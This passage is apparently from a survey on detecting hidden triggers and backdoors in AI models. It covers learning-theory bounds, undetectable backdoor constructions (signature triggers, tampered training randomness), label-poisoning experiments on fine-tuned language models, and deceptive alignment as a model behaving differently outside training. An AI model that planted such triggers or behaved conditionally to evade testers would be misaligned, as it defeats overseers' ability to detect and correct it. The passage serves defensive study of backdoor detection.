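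Mossel and colleagues start from Fourier analysis, which here measures how well each possible parity predicts the behaviour. Each feature has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the answer is 1 if the behaviour appears and −1 if it doesn't. The Fourier coefficient of a set S of features is the product of the answer and the values of all the features in S, averaged over all inputs. The coefficient is 1 or −1 if the parity of S predicts the behaviour perfectly, and 0 if the parity predicts no better than chance.

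If S contains an irrelevant feature, its coefficient is 0, because that feature is a fair coin flip with no connection to the answer or to the other features. So every feature in a set with a non-zero coefficient is relevant. The algorithm estimates the coefficients of single features, then of pairs, then of larger sets, until it finds one that isn't 0. For a k-junta, every coefficient is an integer multiple of 1/2^k, so with enough examples the algorithm can round its estimates to the exact values.

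Once the algorithm has a relevant feature, it divides the examples into those with the feature and those without, and repeats the search in each part. It stops when the answer is constant within every part. It then has all the relevant features and can read off the truth table.

For a conjunction of five balanced features, each feature has a coefficient of 1/16 on its own, so the algorithm can find all five by calculating 1,000 averages, one for each candidate feature. About 25,000 random messages are enough to tell 1/16 from 0 for all 1,000 features with 99 per cent confidence. Brute force needs only about 320 messages, but it has to search through trillions of groups of features.

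For a parity of five features, the only set with a non-zero coefficient is the set of all five, so the Fourier search has to check the same 8.3 trillion groups as brute force. Mossel and colleagues avoid this search by treating each example as a linear equation, since it shows whether the number of relevant features present is odd or even. With 1,000 unknowns, 1,010 random equations identify the parity about 99.9 per cent of the time, and a computer solves them almost at once. The same algebra works for a parity of small ANDs if the algorithm treats each possible AND as a new feature.

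Mossel and colleagues prove that every junta either has a non-zero Fourier coefficient on a fairly small set of variables or is simple enough for the algebraic method to learn. The exponent of 0.7 comes from balancing the two methods on rules that are hard for both, such as the exclusive or of an AND and a long parity.

Few rules are this hard to recover. In a *monotone* junta, where adding a feature can never switch the behaviour off, every relevant feature has a non-zero coefficient of its own. A randomly chosen rule is usually easy too, because the chance that a given feature's own coefficient is 0 is about 14 per cent for a rule on five features and 2.5 per cent for one on ten.

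### Why parity defeats tests of one feature at a time

An analyst who compares triggered with untriggered conversations is looking at averages. Michael Kearns formalised this kind of work in the *statistical query* model. The algorithm can ask for the average of any yes-or-no property of an input and its answer, and it receives that average to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. For example, it can ask how often a message mentions a mortgage and sets off the behaviour. Most of the algorithms in Servedio's survey have a version that uses only such queries, and these versions still work when some examples have randomly wrong answers.

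Parity is the main exception, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all balanced inputs, so testing the wrong one gives no information about the right one. Mossel and colleagues use this to show that q queries with tolerance τ can identify a k-junta only if q/τ² is at least the number of groups of k features. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.01, that means at least 825 million queries for a group of five and at least 2.6 × 10^19 for a group of ten. Unlike most hardness results in this field, this one doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

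The bound doesn't apply to the algebraic method because the method uses individual examples, but this also makes it unreliable when some examples are wrong. If the assistant pushes Northgate on only nine in ten of the messages that meet its condition, some of the equations are false, and solving the system gives a meaningless result. Servedio reports that the best known algorithm for parity with random errors takes time 2^O(n/log n), and that most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Rerunning each input many times can remove most of the errors first, but an analyst who has only a log can't do this.

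The difficulty also depends on the features being balanced. Mossel and colleagues show that for almost any other set of frequencies, every relevant feature of every junta has some correlation with the answer. For example, a parity of five features that are each present in 20 per cent of inputs fires on 56 per cent of the inputs that contain a given one of the five and on 44 per cent of those that don't. A few thousand tests would reveal that difference. Chandrasekaran and Klivans therefore describe the lower bound for juntas as "extremely brittle".

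A tester who designs the inputs therefore faces a trade-off. Setting each feature by a fair coin flip is a good way to trigger conjunctions, but it makes parities hardest to recognise. If the tester instead includes each feature 20 per cent of the time, parities become detectable, but a conjunction of five features fires on one input in 3,125 instead of one in 32. A tester who doesn't know the condition's shape should run some tests at each frequency.

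In real traffic, features also depend on one another. If nurses often write at night, "sent at night" will correlate with a trigger that involves only nurses. Chandrasekaran and Klivans therefore measure a feature's correlation with the answer only among inputs that agree on the features directly connected to it. An irrelevant feature then shows no correlation. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for juntas on up to about log n features, if each feature has few direct connections and the frequencies have a small random component.

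In November 2026, Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* reported an AI proof of a closely related conjecture about *influence*. A feature's influence on a yes-or-no rule is the share of inputs on which changing that feature changes the answer. The theorem shows that if a polynomial of degree d on yes-or-no features has values between 0 and 1 and variance above a fixed level, some feature has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), where poly(d) is a fixed power of d. In a parity, every relevant feature has the greatest possible influence but no correlation with the answer. A tester can measure influence by changing one feature at a time, but a random log rarely contains two inputs that differ in a single feature, so the theorem does not provide a faster algorithm for juntas. It is also of little use for rare triggers, because a rule that fires once in 17,500 messages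 has almost no variance.

### Disjunctions of conjunctions

A DNF is harder to learn because the algorithm doesn't know which firing inputs belong to which term. Long terms rarely hold on uniformly random inputs, so ignoring them adds little error. Karsten Verbeurgt used this in 1990 to learn any DNF with polynomially many terms from random examples in time n^O(log(n/ε)). This *quasi-polynomial* time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It can still be impractical. For 1,000 features and an error of 1 per cent, log(n/ε) is about 17, and 1,000^17 is 10^51.

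Jeffrey Jackson showed in 1997 that with chosen inputs the time falls to a polynomial in the number of features, the number of terms and 1/ε. His algorithm builds on a way of finding large Fourier coefficients without checking every set. With chosen inputs, an algorithm can estimate the total of the squared coefficients for all sets that contain the first feature but not the second, for example. If the total is below a small threshold, such as 0.01, it discards all those sets together. Otherwise it splits them by whether they contain the third feature, and continues. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.01 at most 100 groups can survive any stage, and 1,000 features require at most 200,000 estimates. This search yields a parity that predicts the behaviour slightly better than chance. Jackson's algorithm then gives more weight to the inputs that this parity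 gets wrong, searches again, and combines the parities into one accurate rule.

Both results assume uniform inputs, and progress has been slower for arbitrary distributions. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, give an algorithm that learns any DNF with k terms over n features in time poly(n) × 2^Õ(√k), where the tilde hides slower-growing factors. This was the first improvement since 1992 on a time polynomial in n and 2^k. It raises the number of terms learnable in polynomial time from about log n to about (log n)², or from about 10 to about 100 for 1,000 features, ignoring constants. The algorithm uses chosen inputs to find all but at most 2k of the features in a long term. With those features fixed, the rest of the term is short, and further tests can find it.

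This algorithm also needs *equivalence queries*, in which it proposes a rule and, if the rule is wrong, receives an input on which it fails. Nobody can answer these queries for a tester looking for hidden behaviour. Dana Angluin proposed the usual substitute, which is to draw about (1/ε) log(1/δ) random inputs and look for one on which the rule fails. For a rare term, this takes as many messages as blind search. The theorem therefore takes for granted the part of the tester's work that needs the most messages, which is getting a first example from each term.

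A second paper from the same group, *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025), gives a method that needs only random examples and chosen inputs, and works for any distribution. The method takes quasi-polynomial time to produce a list of candidate terms that very probably includes at least one real term. A tester could then try each candidate on the system. When all the terms have the same number of features, the method learns the whole DNF.

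All these algorithms also assume that the condition has exactly the stated form, but a loosely learned trigger does not. *Agnostic* learning drops this assumption and aims to find a rule almost as accurate as the best one of a given kind. This is much harder, even for conjunctions. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, reduce the time needed for conjunctions from 2^Õ(n^(1/2)) to 2^Õ(n^(1/3)). For 1,000 features, this lowers the exponent from about 32 to 10, ignoring the hidden factors. They treat the permitted excess error as a constant, such as 1 per cent, so the result is of little use if the trigger fires on a much smaller share of inputs.

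### How secure the hardness results are

All known proofs that DNFs are hard to learn rest on unproven assumptions. Any such proof needs an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, an algorithm could quickly find a rule that fits any set of examples. The main results use one of two stronger assumptions.

One assumption concerns random k-SAT formulas, which are lists of randomly chosen constraints on yes-or-no variables. When the list is long enough, almost certainly no assignment satisfies all the constraints, but the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell such a formula from a satisfiable one. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that, if this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n. The other assumption is that *local pseudorandom generators* exist. These stretch a short random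 string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Daniely and Gal Vardi used a version of this assumption to prove that DNFs are hard to learn whenever the number of terms grows with n, however slowly.

In *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025) extend these results to regular expressions, the patterns that search tools use to match text. They turn each term of a DNF into a pattern that fixes some positions in a string and leaves the rest free, then join the patterns with OR. They also prove that regular expressions remain hard to learn under arbitrary distributions, even when the algorithm can choose inputs.

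Assumptions of this sort sometimes turn out to be false. In 2014, Daniely and two colleagues derived the hardness of learning DNFs from a stronger assumption about random constraints, which other researchers soon disproved. In *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), Voss reports that in October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, so it has no practical use. But several results in Servedio's survey, about algorithms that must output a DNF or a decision tree, assume forms of this hypothesis and are no longer supported. The results based on random k-SAT and local generators are unaffected, because they assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

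Even if the assumptions hold, the hardness proofs have little bearing on a trigger with two or three terms, because they apply only when the number of terms grows with the number of features, n. For any fixed k, Valiant's original method learns a k-term DNF in time n^O(k). The proofs also show only that some DNFs are hard to learn under some distributions, so a particular planted trigger may be much easier.

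Lower bounds for one type of algorithm don't always apply to another. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) cites a lower bound of 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) queries for learning DNFs from correlations alone under general distributions. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) considers DNFs with one term in each of several separate blocks of variables. Expressing all of these DNFs as weighted sums over a fixed list of features requires at least 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) features, but an algorithm can learn them to 1 per cent error with 2^Õ(n^(2/9)) general statistical queries.

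### Small average error and rare conditions

The main obstacle to applying this theory to hidden behaviours is the error allowance ε. If a condition fires less often than ε, an algorithm that answers "never" meets the PAC standard. Many of the algorithms for uniform inputs are fast because they use this allowance.

On uniform inputs, the algorithm in *Testable Testing* (2026) searches only rules with at most log(2/ε) features, because cutting a longer conjunction down to that length changes the answer on at most ε/2 of inputs. For an error of 1 per cent, the limit is about eight features. A trigger with twenty features fires on about one input in a million. For such a trigger, the algorithm can satisfy the theorem by returning eight of the twenty features, a rule that fires 4,096 times as often as the real one, or by returning a rule that never fires.

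For a DNF, the algorithm may find one term and miss another. Suppose the assistant pushes Northgate if M AND N holds, or if a particular combination of twenty other features is present. With balanced features, M AND N is true on a quarter of inputs and the long term on about one in a million. Returning M AND N alone would satisfy the guarantees in Verbeurgt's and Jackson's theorems at any ordinary value of ε. If M AND N is an accident of training and an attacker planted the long term, the tester has an accurate rule that leaves out the attacker's trigger.

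Average error is the wrong measure here because it weighs each mistake by how often it occurs in the sample's distribution, whereas an attacker who knows the trigger can send inputs that meet it every time. The PAC guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample. Servedio compares a learner facing other inputs to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest.

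A tester can set ε below the firing rate, but the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε. If ε is half the firing rate, the general bound for conjunctions on 100 features rises from 11,400 examples to about 4 million for the trigger that fires on one message in 17,500, and to about 230 billion for one that fires once in a billion messages. Choosing the inputs doesn't remove this growth if error is still measured as a share of all inputs. According to *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026), even deciding whether a rule is a k-junta or differs from every k-junta on at least a share ε of inputs takes at least on the order of 1/ε chosen tests.

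The better remedy is to change what ε measures. A distribution-free algorithm works on any mixture of inputs, so a tester who has some firing inputs can make them half of the sample, the same balance Kaneko used for scoring. A small error then means the algorithm has described the condition, though it may still miss terms that contributed no firing inputs. In a newer framework, theorists count errors as a share of the firing inputs instead of all inputs, and give the algorithm random firing inputs as well as letting it choose inputs to test. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) shows that, by this stricter standard, an algorithm can efficiently check whether a rule is a DNF of limited size, though the check doesn't reveal the rule.

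### Firing examples and chosen inputs

Two lessons from the theory hold despite these objections. One is that known firing examples are valuable. Eleven were enough to recover the conjunction of three features out of 100, and the number needed doesn't depend on the firing rate. An incident report or a user's complaint can therefore be more useful than millions of tests in which the trigger doesn't fire.

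Firing examples also help with more complicated rules. A natural trigger might require "nurse or midwife" together with "mortgage or remortgage", which is an AND of ORs. *Learning CNF Formulas from Uniform Random Solutions* (2026) analyses an algorithm of Valiant's that learns such rules from firing inputs alone. The algorithm lists every possible OR of limited length and deletes any that a firing input fails to satisfy. With 100 features, there are 19,800 possible ORs of two requirements. Each firing input eliminates about a quarter of the remaining ORs unrelated to the trigger, so after 50 inputs the expected number of unrelated ORs left is about 0.01.

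These calculations assume that the irrelevant features vary across firing examples. If all eleven known cases came from English-speaking users, elimination will keep "the message is in English" as part of the condition. The condition's shape also still matters. Beretta (2025), in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*, proves that learning a junta distribution, which depends on only k features, is computationally equivalent to learning a parity with random errors. A general method for reconstructing the distribution of firing inputs for any junta would therefore also solve this noisy parity problem.

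Visible intermediate steps can make an equally large difference. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies computations that are hard to learn from final answers but easy to learn when the examples include each step. These steps are the learning-theory counterpart of partial signal. The paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that the advantage can disappear when the steps come from two sources that reach the same answers in different ways.

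Chosen inputs are also usually far more useful than random ones. The table compares the best running times discussed here, omitting constants and, in some rows, the dependence on ε.

| Trigger condition | Random examples only | Random examples and chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, any distribution | polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| Parity without errors, any distribution | polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
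| Any k-junta, uniform inputs | about n^(0.6k) | polynomial in n and 2^k |
| DNF with polynomially many terms, uniform inputs | n^O(log(n/ε)) | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| DNF with k terms, any distribution | n^O(k) | poly(n) × 2^Õ(√k) |

Monotone DNFs, in which terms only require features to be present, are no easier to learn than other DNFs from random examples under an arbitrary distribution. Choosing the inputs makes them easier to learn. Angluin's algorithm starts with an input that triggers the behaviour and removes one feature at a time, putting a feature back if the behaviour stops. If the input contains 30 features, after 30 tests every feature still present is necessary, and together they form a complete term. To find another term, the algorithm needs an input that triggers the behaviour but satisfies none of the terms found so far.

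Choosing inputs can also give no advantage. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved that, if certain one-way functions exist, choosing inputs doesn't affect whether DNFs are learnable in polynomial time under arbitrary distributions. Their proof uses digital signatures. If every natural input carries a signature that the tester can't forge, a rule can return an uninformative answer to any input the tester invents, so the tester learns only from natural inputs.

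## Proofs about triggers that can be any computation

The signatures that Angluin and Kharitonov used to make chosen inputs uninformative can also serve as triggers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the assistant pushes Northgate only when a message carries a valid signature. A computer can check this condition almost instantly, but no short combination of features describes it.

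*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can add a trigger of this sort to it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans, and the company then sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval. A tester who can run both the original model and the altered one can't find a single input on which they differ with any feasible amount of computing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

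If a random string is a valid signature with probability 1 in 2^128, a tester trying random inputs has the same chance of firing the trigger as with a conjunction of 128 balanced features. One firing input is enough for the tester to work out the conjunction and write new inputs that meet it. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a tester can't produce a new firing input for a signature trigger, even after seeing many.

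### Testers with queries and testers with weights

That guarantee covers a tester who can only run the model. A tester with the weights may notice that the network contains a signature check, and could then work out the exact condition, but couldn't write a message that meets it without the secret key. Setting the behaviour off once is therefore harder here than recovering its condition, though it is usually easier.

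Goldwasser and colleagues also define a stronger guarantee: that no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. They prove it for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. One proof assumes the hardness of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

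Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that these proofs don't show that the key gives its holder any advantage. In the lattice-based construction, an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more strongly than the key allows. Their own theorem establishes an advantage for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers roughly preserve distances, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The key here is a pattern that its holder can add to any input while barely changing the output, so two very different loan applications could get nearly the same score.

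In this construction, the weights of tampered and honest networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing it uses. An exhaustive search would eventually find a pattern like the key, but honest networks of this kind have such patterns too, so finding one wouldn't show that anyone had planted it.

The theorem doesn't cover standard language models, because they train their first layer. An earlier result does cover some language models, but it relies on *obfuscation*, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs was the original. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the result as far from practical, and it applies only if the honest models also contain obfuscated circuits.

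The lattice assumptions still stand. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards, but that the attack would take more than 2^1000 operations. A panel of cryptographers found that the work gave no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices, the kind on which the backdoor proofs rely.

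A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. If the training algorithm is standard, the user can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer used them, though producing this proof takes far more work than the training. Adding random noise to each input can also break a trigger, provided the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Further training is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature triggers can survive it.

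### Deciding whether a working patch exists

A very simple trigger can also be hard to find if the network around it is complicated. A common trigger in image models is a patch, a conjunction of fixed values for a few fixed pixels. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network has such a trigger. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The tester knows all the weights, which pixels the patch covers, which values those pixels may take and which class the patch should produce. The tester must decide whether any patch makes the network put all inputs carrying it in that class.

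There are 262,144 possible patches of 9 pixels if each pixel can take four values. To confirm that one of them works, the tester has to show that it works on every image. To confirm that none works, the tester has to show that for every patch there is an image on which it fails. This is like asking whether a chess player has a move that wins against every reply.

A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. A patch alone is not such a proof, because checking it means solving another hard problem about all images. Problems of this "exists, for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Wurm proves that patch detection is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

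The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of constraints on yes-or-no variables. One player sets some of the variables, and an opponent then sets the rest and tries to satisfy every constraint. The patch encodes the first player's choices, and the other pixels encode the opponent's. The network counts the satisfied constraints and outputs the target class unless all of them are satisfied. A patch therefore works exactly when the opponent cannot satisfy every constraint, so a fast method for finding patches in any network would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

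One consequence is a limit on scanners that use robustness verifiers, which prove that no small change to a given input alters a network's answer. No such scanner can settle every case with a polynomial number of calls to the verifier, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are equal.

Trigger inversion often lets pixel values vary continuously. In Wurm's networks, a value halfway between yes and no makes a statement and its opposite both false. A continuous search can therefore return a patch even when no patch with permitted values works. Wurm suggests this is one reason inversion methods reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. It is still an open question whether the continuous problem is just as hard.

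The theorem concerns the worst case, so the patches in most real networks may be much easier to find. Its definition also excludes a patch that works on only 99 per cent of images, but includes one that arose by accident. Even so, it shows that a simple trigger can be hard to find, because every trigger in the proof is a plain conjunction and the difficulty comes from the network.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

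*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search for triggers with an easier task. The defender decides whether each input is a trigger when it arrives. For example, a bank might check each loan application before acting on the model's answer.

They define this task as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original yes-or-no function f from some class, such as conjunctions. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing x*, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. The defender then receives the full description of a function, along with an input. These are either f and a random input or f* and x*, each with probability one half, and the defender has to say which.

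The attacker isn't allowed to choose the trigger, because that would make the defender's task impossible. The attacker could take two similar functions and call either one the original, so there would be no way to distinguish adding a backdoor from removing one.

A class is *defendable* if the defender can win almost every time once ε is small enough. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and uses a learning algorithm to learn a new function from the results. With about 1/(5ε) inputs, there is roughly an 80 per cent chance that f and f* agree on all of them. In that case, the new function approximates f, even if the defender was given f*. The defender compares the new function's answer on the suspicious input with the suspect function's answer, repeats this with new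 samples, and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the honest assistant never pushes Northgate, and the backdoored one does so only when twenty balanced features are all present, which happens about once in a million inputs. A sample of 1,000 random inputs contains no such case 99.9 per cent of the time, so the algorithm learns the rule "never". When an input triggers the behaviour, the assistant's output differs from what the learned rule predicts, and the defender flags the input. The defence works because the learner misses rare triggers, which is also why PAC learners are poor at recovering them.

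With unlimited computing power, the defence works if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For conjunctions on 100 features, d is 100, so the defence works if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in 100.

Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) cites a general algorithm that learns trees with s leaves on n features in time n^O(log s), or about 10^30 steps for 1,000 leaves and 1,000 features, ignoring constants. Faster learning algorithms exist for balanced, independent features, but on such inputs the defence of Christiano and colleagues takes only one run of the tree. The defender counts the tests made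 before the leaf and flags the input if there are too many.

This works because only one input in 2^d reaches a given leaf at depth d. Suppose x* reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, and at least one input in 2^(a+b) does. If they disagree on at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion), then a + b is at least 40, so one of the paths has at least 20 questions. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes that deep, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

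The same conjunction can be much harder to spot when the function is written in another form. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, that starts from a DNF with one term of two features and one very long term. In the DNF, the long term stands out because it is almost never true. Read's nested formula behaves identically, but every step in it receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender who looks for unusual combinations would find none.

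Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation both exist. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and changes its output only on the trigger x*. An efficient defender can't predict the correct output on x*, and obfuscation hides the change, so the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

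The trigger in this proof is a single exact input, which is a conjunction of every feature. The trigger can be hidden because the normal behaviour is unpredictable. If an assistant should never recommend Northgate, any recommendation of it immediately exposes the trigger. The proof is therefore relevant to decisions where either answer looks plausible, such as whether to approve a borderline loan.

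Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They also point out that a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger, so knowing how a function came about may make defence feasible.

### Conditions installed through labels

Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. The attacker labels examples according to a secret condition V, for instance by pairing every message that meets V with an answer that promotes Northgate. The architecture, initial weights and random numbers don't depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution the attacker uses to judge whether the backdoor works.

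Kaneko's central lemma is that any training procedure that installs V in this way is also an algorithm for learning V. To predict whether V holds for a new input, one can train a model on the labelled examples, run it on that input, and answer yes if the hidden behaviour appears. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the overall error of these predictions is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

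An attacker therefore can't use labels to install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn, such as a keyed check whose answers look random without the key. If the attacker does install a condition, a defender with equally many labelled examples can rerun the training and recognise triggers just as well. This holds even if the condition uses a secret key, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

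The conclusion about the defender assumes that the defender has the weights and everything the model receives as input, including the system prompt, and knows the training procedure apart from V. It also assumes that the model computes the condition itself, without calling an outside service. For a general bound on the number of examples, Kaneko also assumes that the defender uses a class of functions that contains V and has a polynomial VC dimension, and can efficiently fit a function from this class to the data.

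The most demanding assumption is that the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's distribution, including some that fire the trigger. An attacker who writes the training data can put the trigger in half of the examples, but it may be rare in ordinary traffic. If the trigger is a nurse asking about a mortgage on a weekend, it appears once in 17,500 messages, and a defender would need to sample about 175 million messages to collect 10,000 examples. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights alone doesn't supply such examples, and suggests getting them from red-teaming and investigations of past incidents.

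To test the theory, Kaneko compared two rules of the same form. Each input is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a secret key gives a multiplier for each position. The rule multiplies each number by its multiplier, adds the results, divides by 1,024 and fires if the remainder is at least 512. A *sparse key* has one multiplier of 1 and fifteen of 0, so the rule fires when the number in one secret position is at least 512. A *dense key* has 16 random multipliers. Both rules fire on half of all inputs, but there are only 16 sparse keys and about 10^48 dense ones. The sparse rule's triggers form a convex region, while the dense rule's triggers are usually scattered across the whole space.

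Kaneko fine-tuned four language models to output a fixed phrase when a rule fired, using between 10 and 10,000 triggers. For the defender's side, Kaneko trained the same base models on the same number of labelled examples to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. The table shows both sides' accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Half of the new inputs were triggers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

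| Model | Sparse key, attacker | Sparse key, defender | Dense key, attacker | Dense key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the sparse key, both sides started near chance at 10 triggers and improved together, but with the dense key neither improved with more data. Kaneko also found that attackers and defenders performed similarly on three published text backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice. Attackers averaged 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and defenders 84, 80 and 88 per cent.

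The dense-key models memorised many of their training examples, since they distinguished training triggers from training non-triggers with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because the ability doesn't extend to new inputs. But an attacker who needs only one working input could use a memorised one, and a defender with different examples could not predict it. The model's actual trigger condition would then be a long disjunction of exact inputs.

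Sixteen positions are also too few to make the dense rule cryptographically secure. The experiment relies instead on gradient training failing on this rule for the same reason it fails on parities. Long parities, which are hard to recognise by comparing averages, may therefore also be hard to install through training data.

### How far the results conflict

The impossibility proofs and Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, whose title seems to contradict them, differ in how the attacker puts the condition into the model and in what the tester has to do.

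| Result | How the condition enters the model | The tester's task | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | direct changes to the model | find a firing input by running the model | infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | random numbers used in training | recognise a tampered model from its weights | infeasible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | random numbers in the first layer | recognise a tampered model from its weights | almost impossible, even with unlimited computing |
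| Wurm | any way | decide whether a working patch exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the worst case |
| Christiano and colleagues | the attacker chooses the whole function | recognise a trigger when it arrives | feasible for learnable classes, infeasible for general circuits |
| Kaneko | labels of training data | recover the condition from labelled examples | feasible if the attacker could install it |

These theorems don't contradict each other. Kaneko's lemma limits someone who contributes labelled data to another organisation's training run, but not the company that runs the training, which also controls the random numbers and the weights. A tester who receives a finished model from an untrusted company therefore can't rely on the lemma. The lemma also doesn't cover every form of data poisoning, because Kaneko excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key.

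Even when the lemma applies, it doesn't show that a tester can discover a backdoor. A few firing examples would be enough to identify Khilar's four-token trigger phrase, but a tester with no such examples and no partial signal would have almost no chance of finding it.

How much the impossibility proofs matter in practice depends on who might tamper with a model. Kaneko notes that most backdoors in language model research enter through labels, while every known cryptographic backdoor uses some other route. But those other routes also work in networks more complex than the simple ones in the proofs. Kaneko cites Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

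Neither account fits hidden behaviour well when there is no attacker, because nobody draws the trigger at random or labels examples with it. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for one such case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. A defence that learns a new model could reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process created it. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in methods that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does. Such a method could detect the part of a model that recognises a trigger, since that part might be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs.

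## Experiments on programs and circuits with planted triggers

A fault in a conventional program can be set to appear only when a condition is met, like a hidden behaviour in a language model, but a tester can record exactly which parts of the program each input reaches. Conventional programs therefore show how much a tester can gain from watching how a system reaches its answer. Researchers have planted thousands of such faults in programs and circuits and counted how many each testing method triggers.

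### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Many modern fuzzers are based on American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop that these fuzzers share. The fuzzer takes an input from a queue and changes it. At first it makes systematic changes, such as flipping each bit in turn. Later it makes several random changes at once or joins pieces of two inputs. It runs the program on each changed input, adds the input to the queue if it reached new code, and otherwise discards it. Over time, the queue fills with inputs that get deeper into the program.

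*Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the strengths and limits of this method with two small programs that both crash on the word MAZE. One program compares all four characters with MAZE in a single step. The other checks the characters one at a time, in order, and continues only if each one matches. Both programs have the same trigger condition, a conjunction of four bytes.

A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, four-byte inputs. In the program with the single comparison, XXXX and MXXX reach the same code, so the fuzzer discards MXXX and may have to try all 4.3 billion inputs. In the nested program, MXXX reaches the check for A, so the fuzzer keeps it and goes on to find MAXX, MAZX and MAZE. Each letter takes at most 256 tries, so all four take at most 1,024. In a comparison in *Angora* (2018), AFL managed about 1,000 runs a second on the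 slowest program. At that speed, finding MAZE takes about a second in the nested program and up to 50 days in the program with the single comparison.

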